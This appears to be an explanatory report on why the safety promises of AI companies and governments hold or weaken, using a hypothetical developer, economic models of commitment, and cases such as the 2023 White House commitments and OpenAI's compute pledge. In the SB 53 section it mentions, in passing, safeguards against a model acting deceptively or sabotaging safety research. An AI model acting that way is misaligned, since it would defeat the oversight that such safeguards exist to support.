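# Trust-based and structurally enforced commitments in AI governance

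## What makes an institution's promise binding?

AI governance relies heavily on promises. Companies promise to test their models, limit some uses, pause work if a danger appears, or disclose what they find, and governments make similar promises about how they will supervise and use AI. Some of these promises last only as long as the people in charge want to keep them, while others last because someone else can notice a breach and act on it. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have long studied this difference in other settings, such as kings borrowing money and legislatures granting charters.

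Larkfield is a hypothetical frontier developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. Its chief executive announces that Larkfield will not release a new model until an outside laboratory has tested it for dangerous capabilities, and she means it. Eighteen months later, the next model is ready and a competitor is about to launch, but the laboratory needs six more weeks to finish testing.

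If Larkfield waits only because its chief executive still wants to wait, its promise is a trust-based commitment, which means that whether it is kept depends on what the office-holder wants. The office-holder is the person or group that currently decides for an institution, such as a chief executive, board, minister or president. The promise is a structurally enforced commitment if someone outside the promisor's control can detect a breach and can stop or punish it. For example, a regulator could learn of an untested release and fine the company, or a court could halt the release. Both detection and power are necessary, because a regulator that can levy fines but never sees the test records cannot enforce much.

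Trust-based and structurally enforced commitments are two ends of a scale. Even a bare announcement has some enforcement behind it, since customers and employees may leave a company that breaks its promise. A criminal statute, at the other end, still depends on a prosecutor who is willing to use it.

### Five questions

A promise's place on the scale depends first on who can change it. Larkfield's chief executive can withdraw her announcement in an afternoon. Entrenchment makes a rule harder to change than an ordinary decision, for example by requiring a supermajority or a second body's consent. Lawyers and political scientists use the term "veto player" for a person or body that must agree to a change.

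Whether a promise is binding also depends on its verifiability, the degree to which an outsider can establish, with evidence that would stand up before a third party, whether the promisor kept it. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) listed promises that fail this test: a vote sold in a secret election, an employee's undertaking not to steal from inventory, and a country's agreement to stimulate exports "as much as possible". He proposed basing the bargain on something observable, even if that is not what the parties really care about. An outsider can check whether a signed laboratory report predates Larkfield's release, but would find it much harder to establish whether the laboratory looked thoroughly.

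The third question is who can act on a breach. To bring a complaint in court, a person needs standing, the legal right to bring it. Textbooks of Schelling's day counted the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges. Schelling saw that this was a privilege because nobody would lend to or contract with a company that could not be sued. A member of the public who merely read Larkfield's announcement would ordinarily have no standing to sue over a breach.

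A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe because breaking it would be impossible or would leave the promisor worse off. Money and Banking, an economics website, argues that promises about economic policy lack credibility unless institutions impose serious consequences on future policymakers who break them. Larkfield's six weeks may be worth a great deal of revenue, so a fine that looks large may still be worth paying.

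The last question is who appoints the people who answer the first four. Suppose Larkfield sets up a safety committee with the power to block a release. If the chief executive picks its members and can dismiss them, the committee adds little more than a procedural step.

### The same promise in six forms

Larkfield could make its promise in several legal forms. The table gives typical answers; the details vary by country and by drafting.

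| Form | Who can change it | Who can see a breach | Who can act | What a breach costs | Who appoints these people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | The chief executive | Staff; outsiders only if test and release dates are public | Customers, employees, the press | Mainly reputation | The company appoints those who decide |
| Internal policy | Management or the board | Staff, and any auditor the company admits | Management or the board | Whatever management decides | The company |
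| Contract | Both parties together | The other party, if the terms give it access | The other party, in court | Damages or a court order | Each party picks its own people; the state appoints judges |
| Charter clause | Directors and shareholders, by a set procedure | Directors, and shareholders with access to records | Directors, or shareholders with standing | A court order, or directors' seats | Shareholders, in most companies |
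| Statute | The legislature | A regulator, if the law gives it access | A regulator or public prosecutor | Fines or a ban on release | Voters and the government |
| Constitutional rule | A supermajority, often with a second body | Courts and litigants, once a dispute arises | Courts, when someone with standing sues | The offending act loses its legal force | Several bodies, often at different times |

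A public statement has some force because it puts the institution's reputation at stake. Schelling called the pledge of one's reputation a potent and sometimes the only means of commitment, though it works only if both the promise and the outcome become known. A commenter on the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, listed other consequences of dropping a public pledge, including liability for deceptive advertising and, at listed companies, for misleading shareholders. Wildeford adds in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that industry practice which began as voluntary commitments can become the basis of negligence lawsuits. These consequences are real, but most of them come late. A negligence suit requires an injured person, and by then Larkfield's model has been on the market for some time.

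The safety framework, the best-known instrument in AI governance, is an internal policy that a developer publishes to state which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a close real-world counterpart to Larkfield's promise. As Fortune (2026) described it, the company will not release a model rated "high" risk in any area the framework covers until it has put safeguards in place. Publishing a framework lets outsiders compare the developer's conduct with the text, but does not by itself give them a say over either.

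A contract gives a second party the right to sue, but that party can also release the promisor. In Schelling's example, a buyer willing to pay $20,000 for a house makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. The seller can pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. This weakness is worse in Larkfield's contract with its testing laboratory, because the laboratory would like Larkfield to hire it again. Schelling noted that if the buyer bet with many people, rounding them all up might be prohibitively expensive. By the same reasoning, it is harder for Larkfield to get a clause waived by forty customers than by one laboratory.

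A clause in a company's charter, its founding document, binds later executives until directors and shareholders amend it. Some AI developers are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. This duty is looser than a requirement to test a model before release, however, and a shareholder who stands to profit from an early release is unlikely to sue over it.

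Statutes take the decision away from the company. They bind Larkfield firmly but barely constrain the legislature, because, as Law (2005) explains in *The Paradox of Omnipotence*, a body that can make any law can also repeal it. In seventeenth-century England, the king could repudiate his debts, so creditors charged him higher interest than they charged his wealthy subjects. The constitutional settlement after the revolution of 1688 stopped this by giving Parliament control of taxation and judges more secure tenure, and the Crown could then borrow far more at lower rates. But according to Law, the settlement only moved the problem to Parliament, which now cannot bind itself.

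A constitutional rule tries to solve this by preventing an ordinary majority from changing the text. Law describes the usual design as a provision that is very hard to amend, together with judges whom the government cannot easily replace. This design relies on separation of powers, the division of making, executing and judging rules among bodies that can check one another. It also relies on judicial review, the power of courts to set aside acts of government that break a higher law or exceed legal authority. Constitutions mostly constrain governments, so Larkfield's promise would have to be rewritten to fit into one, perhaps as a rule that no public authority may license a model without an outside test.

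The rows also combine. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes SB 53, a California statute in force since January 2026 that requires major AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and forbids misleading statements about compliance. Penalties could run into millions of dollars. The company still writes the framework and may revise it. Under SB 53, the state therefore decides the third and fourth questions, while the office-holder still decides most of the first.

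### Breach, amendment and reinterpretation

Suppose Larkfield releases its model before the laboratory has finished testing it. That is a breach if the promise was still in force and covered the release. But if the board voted in March to drop the testing requirement, by a procedure it had the right to use, and the release followed in April, Larkfield amended its promise and did not breach it. People who relied on the promise may feel equally let down, but a court or regulator can enforce only the text in force on the day of the release. A company that can amend its promise this easily seldom needs to breach it.

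Reinterpretation changes what a promise covers without changing its wording. Larkfield might argue that the laboratory did test the model three months earlier, although engineers have since trained it further. The voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023 left room for this kind of argument. They included red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful behavior out of a system. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* pointed out that the text did not settle whether outside experts would see the version about to be released or an earlier one, or how their findings would affect the decision to release. Schelling, writing about bargaining, called this move "casuistry". A negotiator who has decided to give way needs an excuse, preferably a reading of the original commitment under which he has not given way.

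A dispute from February 2026 shows how hard the categories can be to separate in practice. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its framework, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework then required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by not putting them in place. OpenAI rejected the allegation. According to Nolan, the company called the framework's wording ambiguous and pointed to the safety report it published with the model, which said the extra safeguards applied only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked that ability,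 but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on proxy tests.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, complained that OpenAI had neither admitted departing from its plan nor updated the plan before the release, and was instead claiming that the criteria were ambiguous. He thought the criteria were clear and that OpenAI was presenting a breach as a question of interpretation. The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, so the charge remained an allegation.

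Whether a narrow reading of a promise is an evasion depends a good deal on who chooses it. Law recounts the *Charles River Bridge* case of 1837. Massachusetts had chartered a private toll bridge and later chartered a competing one that would in time become free. The first bridge's owners argued that this broke the state's promise to them, but their charter did not expressly grant a monopoly, and the US Supreme Court ruled for the state. Justice Story warned in dissent that investors would stop trusting such grants. Still, Massachusetts had not appointed the judges who accepted its reading, whereas OpenAI supplied its own reading in a document it issued on the day of release. SB 53 at least makes it possible for someone other than OpenAI to make the final interpretation.

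### Commitment devices

A commitment device removes or penalizes a future option so that a promise will survive a later change of mind. The standard example is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering toward them, so he told his crew to bind him to the mast and to tighten the ropes if he begged for release. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955), which uses that passage of the *Odyssey* as its epigraph, analyzes time inconsistency, where the action that was best to promise is no longer the best one to take when the time comes.

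Strotz modeled a person who divides a fixed stock of consumption over several years and gives each future moment a weight λ(t) based on how far away it is. In 1957, the person will still follow a 1956 plan for dividing consumption between 1957 and 1958 only if they give the two years the same relative weight as they did in 1956. For that to hold at every date, the weight must shrink at a constant rate, λ(t) = k^t. With any other pattern, the person keeps abandoning earlier plans, even when events turn out as expected. Someone who foresees this can precommit, by closing off the option or arranging a penalty for the later self, or can choose only among plans that the later self will follow. Larkfield could likewise post a bond that it forfeits on an untested release, or promise less, such as a wait of at most four weeks.

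Schelling's devices were instead meant to change what other people expect. Someone who visibly cannot retreat may get a better bargain than someone who can. Law separates the two purposes by distinguishing effective commitments, which actually constrain the person who makes them, from persuasive ones, which only have to convince others that they do. His example of a persuasive commitment is the sinking fund that Robert Walpole introduced in eighteenth-century Britain, which reassured the public that the government would repay the national debt, although repayment was not the fund's purpose. A persuasive commitment is enough for a company that wants to calm its critics, but the critics need an effective one. That is a good reason to check a commitment against the five questions rather than rely on the announcement.

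The comparison with Ulysses has an important limit. Ulysses was bound by his own order, but Larkfield's chief executive may have left before the test falls due, and her successor never promised anything. Contracts and debts remain in force under new management because they bind the company as a legal person, but a statement of intent has no such mechanism.

Constitutional theorists have argued over whether constitutions are a form of self-binding. Elster (2000), in *Ulysses Unbound*, notes that many writers have thought so, and quotes Spinoza on Persian kings who could not repeal their own established laws. Elster came to think that framers often aim to bind other people, such as future majorities. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks how the consent of the governed can be reconciled with a convention that settled matters before they were born. *Ulysses Rebound*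 calls this kind of worry the "binding-others problem" and also describes a "non-bindingness problem", roughly that anyone who binds himself can also release himself. It rejects both objections because whether someone is committed is often outside that person's control. For a company such as Larkfield, this is true of a statutory obligation but not of a promise made only in a blog post.

This report tests the thesis that trust-based commitments weaken when office-holders or their incentives change, and that those outsiders cannot verify weaken soonest. It also tests the claim that a promise lasts longer when people whom the promisor neither appoints nor pays can detect a breach and act on it. Evidence against these claims would include companies keeping unenforced promises through changes of leadership and heavy commercial pressure, or statutes and contracts failing as quickly as promises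 made in press releases.

The thesis does not assume bad faith. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher attributes the weakening of safety pledges to a system in which companies write their own rules and judge their own performance under competitive pressure, and explicitly rules out negligence as the cause. Larkfield's chief executive meant what she announced, and her successor may sincerely believe that six weeks is too long to wait.

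## Why does a sincere promise weaken when its maker leaves office?

Larkfield's promise to wait for its outside laboratory can fail in several ways after the chief executive announces it. She may conclude, while still in office, that waiting no longer makes sense. A successor may have other aims. The staff who knew how to carry out the promise may leave, or the board may seek a chief executive who wants to drop it. These causes often combine, but a remedy for one may not address the others.

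### Time inconsistency

A promise can fail even when its maker stays in office and keeps the same aims. In Strotz's model, people abandon their plans because the relative weights they give to different years shift. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that time inconsistency also arises when a government has fixed goals that everyone shares and knows exactly what effects its policies will have.

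In one of their examples, society is better off if nobody builds on a flood plain, but once houses stand there, dams and levees are worth their high cost. If people believed the government would never build levees, they would stay away. But they can predict that it will build them once the houses are there, so they build, and the Army Corps of Engineers then builds the levees. Everyone acts sensibly at each step, but the result is worse than if a law had banned the houses at the start.

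The general argument can be shown with two periods, in which the government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, the public chooses actions x₁ and x₂, and everyone wants to maximize the same objective, S(x₁, x₂, π₁, π₂). The public's first action depends partly on the policy it expects in the second period. A government planning at the outset therefore considers both the effect of π₂ in the second period and the effect of expecting π₂ on x₁. By the second period, the public has already chosen x₁, so the government no longer has a reason to consider the effect on x₁. Kydland and Prescott call a policy "consistent" if it is the best choice at every date, given past decisions and given that later governments will choose in the same way. A consistent policy is optimal only if π₂ does not affect x₁ or changes in x₁ do not affect S.

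For Larkfield, x₁ could be a hospital's decision to sign a five-year contract because the company promises outside testing. Eighteen months later, the hospital has rebuilt its records system around Larkfield's model and cannot easily leave. The chief executive cares about safety as much as before, but she promised to wait partly to win the hospital's business, and that reason no longer counts in favor of waiting. Kydland and Prescott stress that even a policymaker who weighs the whole future correctly can have no reason to honor expectations that people have already acted on.

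The promisor also suffers if people expect this. In the best-known application, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than the public expected. A government that sets policy afresh each year is tempted to create a little surprise inflation, but the public anticipates this, so the country gets more inflation and no extra jobs. Hospitals that doubt Larkfield's promise would likewise pay less from the start. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, thought this problem more surprising than the ancient complaint about greedy rulers, because it arises even in a society of identical households.

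A promise can weaken before its maker leaves office. Kydland and Prescott point out that a change of administration immediately affects what people expect. If Larkfield's customers learn in June that a new chief executive will take over in January, they can discount the promise right away.

### Successors with other aims

*Institutional commitments and democracy* (Sánchez-Cuenca, 1997) quotes the political scientist Terry Moe on two separate commitment problems facing a party that controls a parliamentary system. The party can go back on a deal with its own supporters, and it cannot stop a later government from undoing the deal. Larkfield's chief executive could curb her own temptation to release an untested model by agreeing to forfeit her bonus if she does, but that agreement would not bind her successor, who will negotiate a different contract.

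Sánchez-Cuenca illustrates the second problem with a religious government that wants shops to close on Sundays. The government isn't tempted to let them open, so it hardly needs to bind itself, but it writes the rule into the constitution because the next government might repeal an ordinary law.

Moe calls this predicament political uncertainty, meaning that those who hold public authority today do not know who will hold it tomorrow. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2001) recounts his observation that a winning group can design an agency however it likes but does not own it, so whoever wins next may lawfully dismantle it. De Figueiredo also quotes Alexander Hamilton, who thought that new leaders often see undoing a predecessor's work as the best proof of their own ability. A new chief executive at Larkfield might feel similar pressure if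 the board hired her to turn the company around.

Moe argued that politicians who expect to be replaced will insulate their programs. They write detailed mandates, staff agencies with professionals who guard their autonomy, and limit later politicians' oversight. The protections that stop opponents from redirecting an agency also make it hard for its creators to correct. Moe thought this insulation explained why so many public bodies look badly designed by ordinary managerial standards.

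In 1991, the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle, writing about government commitment, used the phrase "motivational commitments" for plans that nobody has an incentive to depart from. Sánchez-Cuenca objects that these are not commitments, because a plan that everyone wants to follow needs no device to keep them to it. Such a plan is still vulnerable to turnover, because a successor may not share the motive for following it.

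Uncertainty about who will govern can also protect promises. De Figueiredo models two groups that alternate in office at random, each able to spare or dismantle the other's programs. A group that expects to lose power soon has a reason to spare its rival's programs, because it will want the same treatment when it is out of office. He finds that greater electoral uncertainty makes cooperation possible under a wider range of conditions, provided the gains from cooperating are large enough. When one group is almost sure to keep winning, it has little reason to fear retaliation, and only the weaker group insulates its programs on the rare occasions when it holds power.

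This result fits political parties much better than companies. A party that loses an election may return to power in four years, but a departing chief executive seldom comes back. Her successor gains little from leaving her policies in place unless others, such as directors who serve under both, will remember how he behaved.

### Lost knowledge and loyalty

A successor who fully intends to keep Larkfield's promise may still not know what it requires. Suppose the original team understood "tested" to mean that the laboratory would retest the model after retraining it. Nobody wrote this down, because everyone who needed to know had been at the meeting. Three years later, the head of testing and both her deputies have left, and the new team interprets the word differently.

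In *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, Kreps (1990) describes what such understandings do. According to Itoh's *A Retrospective* (2016), Kreps starts from the fact that no contract can cover every situation in advance. When something unforeseen happens, someone must decide what to do, and others must be able to judge whether that person acted fairly. Kreps sees corporate culture as the principles an organization uses to make and judge these decisions, and the ways it teaches them. Itoh also cites the economists Gibbons and Henderson, who argue that managers sometimes know what good practice is and try hard to introduce it, but fail because the organization lacks a clear shared understanding of it. A well-meaning successor at Larkfield could fail for the same reason.

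The same difficulty arises when several organizations cooperate. *Breeding Cooperation* (2019), a study of public goods games in which membership changes between generations, describes high turnover as a major challenge for collaborative institutions and argues that members must pass cooperative norms on to newcomers. *Organizations and Overlapping Generations Games* (Lagunoff and Matsui, 2001), a theoretical paper, assumes that each newcomer has the same preferences as the person she replaces but saw nothing that happened before she arrived. So even when successors share their predecessors' aims, their conduct may depend on what their predecessors communicate to them.

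It is easier to pass on information about a promise to a successor than loyalty to it. A person who made a public promise may feel that breaking it would be dishonorable, and colleagues who joined because of it may threaten to resign. Larkfield's next chief executive can read the testing policy and the meeting minutes without feeling that obligation or pressure.

### Choosing a successor who dislikes the promise

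The people who choose a successor may base their choice on their views about the promise. If Larkfield's investors blame the outside tests for a lost contract, the board can look for a chief executive known for fast releases without ever voting on the testing policy.

An appointment can also weaken a policy that formally remains in place. Sisak and Swank (2026), in *Trust and Policy Capacity*, model politicians who choose the officials responsible for designing policies. The politicians hire capable people when they have no elections to worry about. In a polarized society, however, electoral concerns may lead politicians who are skeptical of a policy to appoint less capable officials. This makes the state worse at designing the policy, which affects whether later office-holders carry it out. Larkfield could similarly keep its testing rule but put someone ineffective in charge of it. Customers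 could check that the post of head of testing still exists, but they could not easily judge whether the new head is competent.

### How long does a promise survive turnover?

A short calculation shows how quickly these effects add up. Let h be the chance that an office changes hands in a given year, and q the chance that a successor keeps the promise. The promise survives the year if the office-holder stays, which has probability 1 − h, or if she leaves and her successor keeps it, which has probability hq. The total is 1 − h(1 − q), so the chance of surviving n years is

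(1 − h(1 − q))ⁿ.

If the yearly chance of turnover is 20% (h = 0.2) and successors keep the promise 70% of the time, the promise has a 94% chance of surviving each year and about a 54% chance of lasting ten years. If successors keep it 90% of the time, the chance of lasting ten years rises to about 82%. These inputs are illustrations, not estimates for any actual company or government.

The formula depends on turnover and the successor's chance of dropping the promise only through their product, h(1 − q), so halving either one has the same effect. The promise has about a 74% chance of lasting ten years if h = 0.1 and q = 0.7, or if h = 0.2 and q = 0.85. In this model, Larkfield could get the same benefit by lengthening its chief executives' terms or by choosing successors more carefully.

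The value of q depends heavily on who appoints the successor, even when the pool of candidates is the same. Suppose 70% of qualified candidates would keep the promise, and the board interviews three of them. A board that wants to drop the promise needs only one candidate who would drop it, so q falls to 0.7³, or about 0.34, and the ten-year survival rate falls to about 24%. A board that wants to preserve the promise needs only one who would keep it, so q rises to about 0.97 and the survival rate to about 95%.

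The formula assumes that incumbents never defect, so a promise can fail only when the office changes hands. It also assumes that each successor's decision is independent of earlier ones and that nobody revives a lapsed promise. The assumption about incumbents is the most generous, since time inconsistency gives even the original promisor a reason to break her word. If an incumbent also had a 5% chance of defecting each year, the 54% figure would fall to about 32%.

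### When does an incumbent keep her word?

Whether an incumbent defects depends on what she stands to lose. Suppose that breaking the promise gains Larkfield's chief executive 10, once, in whatever unit she cares about. With probability d, outsiders detect the breach. She then loses 4 a year in trust and business, starting next year and continuing until her term ends. She values each year's losses at 0.9 times those of the year before. With T years left, her expected loss is

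d × 4 × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ᵀ).

If the chance of detection is d = 0.9 and she has five years left, she expects to lose 13.3 by breaking the promise, which is more than her gain of 10, so she keeps it. With two years left and the same chance of detection, she expects to lose only 6.2 and breaks it. She also breaks it if she has five years left but the chance of detection is 0.3, because she then expects to lose only 4.4.

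The table gives her expected loss for other combinations. She keeps the promise wherever the figure is above 10.

| Years left in office | d = 0.3 | d = 0.6 | d = 0.9 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 8.8 | 9.8 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 7.4 | 11.1 | 12.4 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 8.8 | 13.3 | 14.7 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 14.1 | 21.1 | 23.4 |

An office-holder who will leave soon can gain by breaking the promise even if she is certain to be caught. With three years left, she can lose at most 9.8, which is less than she gains. Audits and disclosure rules can raise the probability of detection, d, but they cannot lengthen the period over which she bears the loss.

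A promise can also fail simply because breaches are hard to detect. Even an office-holder who expected to stay forever could lose only 36 in total, so she would gain by breaking the promise if the chance of detection were below about 28%. At d = 0.3, she keeps it only if she has at least 25 years left, which is longer than most people lead an organization. The exact thresholds depend on the example's numbers, but similar limits appear whenever the yearly penalty is modest compared with the gain.

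A successor may face a smaller penalty for breaking a promise than the leader who made it. If the public treats her decision as a new policy rather than a broken promise, the loss might be 2 a year. With five years left and a 0.9 chance of detection, she then expects to lose 6.6 and drops the promise, although her predecessor would have kept it in the same circumstances. This is one reason a change of leadership can be dangerous even when the new leader expects a long term.

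### Can a reputation outlive the people who built it?

The calculation above covers only the period before the office-holder leaves. But Larkfield continues after that, and customers may go on distrusting the company for years. If its members have a reason to care about that distrust, short terms need not make a promise unreliable.

Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, argued that an organization with no end date gives members who serve for a limited time an incentive to cooperate more than they would in a one-time interaction. This depends on overlapping generations, in which new members arrive while older ones are still there.

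Suppose an organization has one junior and one senior member, and everyone serves one year as a junior and then one as a senior. A member who works gives up 3 and produces a benefit of 2 for each of them. If members considered only the current year, nobody would work, because each would give up 3 to get 2. But suppose they follow a rule that juniors work as long as every earlier junior did, and seniors do not work. A junior who works loses 1 this year but receives 2 next year from the following junior's effort, which is worth 1.8 today at a discount factor of 0.9. If she shirks, the next junior shirks too, and she gets nothing next year. She therefore works, and every later junior faces the same choice.

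The senior member does nothing in this arrangement because nobody can reward or punish her after she leaves. *Sustaining Cooperation Through Strategic Self-Interested Actions* (Lancia and Russo, 2018) builds on Cremer's model and shows that the departing member always shirks. In Dickson and Shepsle's *Working and Shirking*, members contribute until a certain age and then stop. Cremer concluded that it can be best to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks. This fits a law firm better than an AI company, where the person deciding whether to release an untested model is likely to be among the most senior and may be close to leaving.

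Theory predicts more cooperation when careers are longer. Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved that members can sustain approximately any mutually beneficial outcome if they serve long enough and overlap for long enough. *Commitment, Deference, and Legislative Institutions* (1995) applies this idea to a model legislature, which can keep commitments across generations because its members do not all leave at once. Alesina and Spear, in *An Overlapping Generations Model of Electoral Competition*, similarly treat a political party as a sequence of candidates with short time horizons, whose interests may conflict with the party's. They suggest transfers between generations to bring those interests closer together.

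Kreps addresses the departing member's problem by giving her something to sell. In his theory, the reputation belongs to the company rather than to any individual. *Kreps (1990)* (2010), a set of study notes on his chapter, describes the simplest version. A seller buys a trusted name at the start of a period, deals with customers under it, and can resell it for the same price if she has not abused their trust. A seller about to retire then has as much reason to behave well as one who is just starting, because cheating would destroy the name's resale value.

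In the earlier example, suppose Larkfield loses 4 a year indefinitely after a detected breach, whoever is in charge. For a chief executive with two years left, the losses after she leaves have a present value of about 29. If the chance of detection is 0.9, she keeps the promise as long as she bears at least 15% of those later losses, perhaps through shares she cannot sell for many years. If the chance is 0.3, she would have to bear about 91%. Deferred pay can do much to offset a short term in office, but very little if outsiders cannot see what the company does.

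The successor must inherit the reputation too. If Larkfield's customers forgive the company whenever it appoints a new chief executive, its earlier reputation, good or bad, does not affect her. A merger or a change of name could have the same effect. Itoh emphasizes that Kreps's argument works only if each short-lived decision-maker has a stake in keeping the company's good name. The economists Holmstrom and Tirole wrote in 1989 that nobody had clarified why individuals do not "milk the firm's reputation", a remark quoted at the start of a paper on corporate reputation by Rietz and his co-authors. Holmstrom and Tirole supposed that shareholders' incentives must somehow trickle down through the hierarchy.

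Outsiders and incoming members must also be able to see past conduct. In the example with one junior and one senior, suppose the next junior notices shirking only half the time. A junior who shirks then saves 1 and expects to lose 0.9, so cooperation collapses. Lancia and Russo study a harder case in which members see only the organization's results, which may be bad even when everyone worked. Members must sometimes punish innocent people, because otherwise shirkers would face no penalty. The resulting loss equals the gain from shirking divided by L − 1, where L is how many times more likely a bad result is after shirking than after honest work. The loss is therefore as large as the gain from shirking when L is 2, and a tenth of it when L is 11. Lancia and Russo suggest linking rewards to a related activity that members can observe, much as Schelling advised negotiators to base a bargain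 on something visible.

Even when all these conditions hold, members may not cooperate. If every member expects the others to shirk, each does best to shirk, and Lancia and Russo note that this is also an equilibrium. Laboratory evidence suggests that people do not easily reach the cooperative equilibrium. *Cooperation in an Overlapping Generations Experiment* (2001) mainly found that participants failed to exploit the structure of the game over time. *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* (2018) compared groups that replaced one member at a time with groups that replaced both members together. Newcomers to the overlapping groups responded to the group's history, as the theory predicts, but this did not raise cooperation substantially, and the paper reported "at best weak support" for the benefits of overlap. These experiments leave out much of what a company can use to teach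 newcomers, including training, written rules and years of working together, but they still count against assuming that staggered terms alone will preserve a promise.

Larkfield's owners might also value a different reputation from the one its promise created. In Kreps's theory, a good name survives because someone will pay for it. If customers pay mainly for fast and capable models, an early release could raise the company's value even after everyone learns that it skipped the outside test. Owning shares would then give the departing chief executive a reason to break the promise.

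## How have AI companies' voluntary promises fared?

Larkfield is fictional, but real AI companies have made similar promises since at least 2018 and have dropped or weakened several of them. The largest set dates from 2023, when the Biden administration persuaded fifteen companies to accept eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

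### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed voluntary commitments in July 2023, and the White House (2023) announced a second group of companies that September. The companies promised to red-team their models, share information about risks, and protect model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. They also promised to reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities, help people identify AI-generated audio and images, and publish reports on what their models can do. The last two commitments were to research risks to society and to use AI on problems such as climate change.

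Some of the commitments called for outside oversight, but as O'Brien and Miller reported at the time, the text did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. The July version applied only to models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, so a company could argue that it did not cover a new model slightly weaker than a rival's best. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

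In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what the sixteen companies had done. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the commitments' wording. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity practices for the weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it satisfied the indicator. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6% of them. The whole team settled the rest.

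In the paper's preprint, the average score is 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13.3%. The companies did worst on model-weight security, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and none met all three indicators. The preprint also gives this average as 22.9% in one place, but that cannot be right, because if the other five companies each met at most two of the three indicators, the average could not exceed 20.8%.

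These scores measure what companies disclosed. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged them to publish anything, so a company that scored zero on weight security may have guarded its weights well but kept quiet because describing its defenses would help an attacker. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators, which suggests that the others could safely disclose more.

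High scores can also mislead. Companies averaged 92.2% on identifying AI-generated content partly because many make no audio or image models and passed automatically. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organizations, although Wang and colleagues note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

The scores fit the idea that companies keep the promises that suit them anyway. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments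 better. If they are right, signing may have changed little about how the companies behaved.

The administration that received these promises left office in January 2025. After the 2024 election, FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reported that only some of the signatories would say explicitly that they still stood by them. Inflection said it did, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody formally withdrew the commitments, so they nominally remained in force after the departure of the officials who had asked for them and might have asked about progress.

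### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to study how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led it. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years.

In May 2024, both leaders resigned. Leike wrote that safety had increasingly "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Goldman (2024) reported that OpenAI was folding the team into its broader research. A few days later, Kahn (2024) reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that it had never received the promised computing power. According to Quartz's summary of the report, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and its allocation never came close to 20%. OpenAI did not immediately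 respond to Quartz's request for comment.

The evidence for a breach comes from unnamed sources, and the pledge's wording makes a breach hard to confirm. OpenAI had not published how much computing power it had secured, so outsiders could not work out what 20% of it was. The words "to date" also fixed the amount in July 2023. If OpenAI had 100 units then and 500 a few years later, the pledge would still be for 20 units, only 4% of the larger total. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1–2% of compute, but the figure's significance depends on which total the investigators used. And because OpenAI gave itself four years without setting a yearly minimum, it could have said in the first year that most of the computing power was still to come, though dissolving the team made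 that defense much weaker.

Turnover cannot explain the refusals, since they happened while the team still existed. Sam Altman was also chief executive both when OpenAI made the pledge and when it dissolved the team, though the board dismissed him for a few days in November 2023. Chips given to the team could not be used for products, and this sacrifice grew as demand for ChatGPT rose. The departures probably mattered more afterward, because the people with the strongest personal reasons to insist on the pledge had left.

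### Google's pledge on weapons

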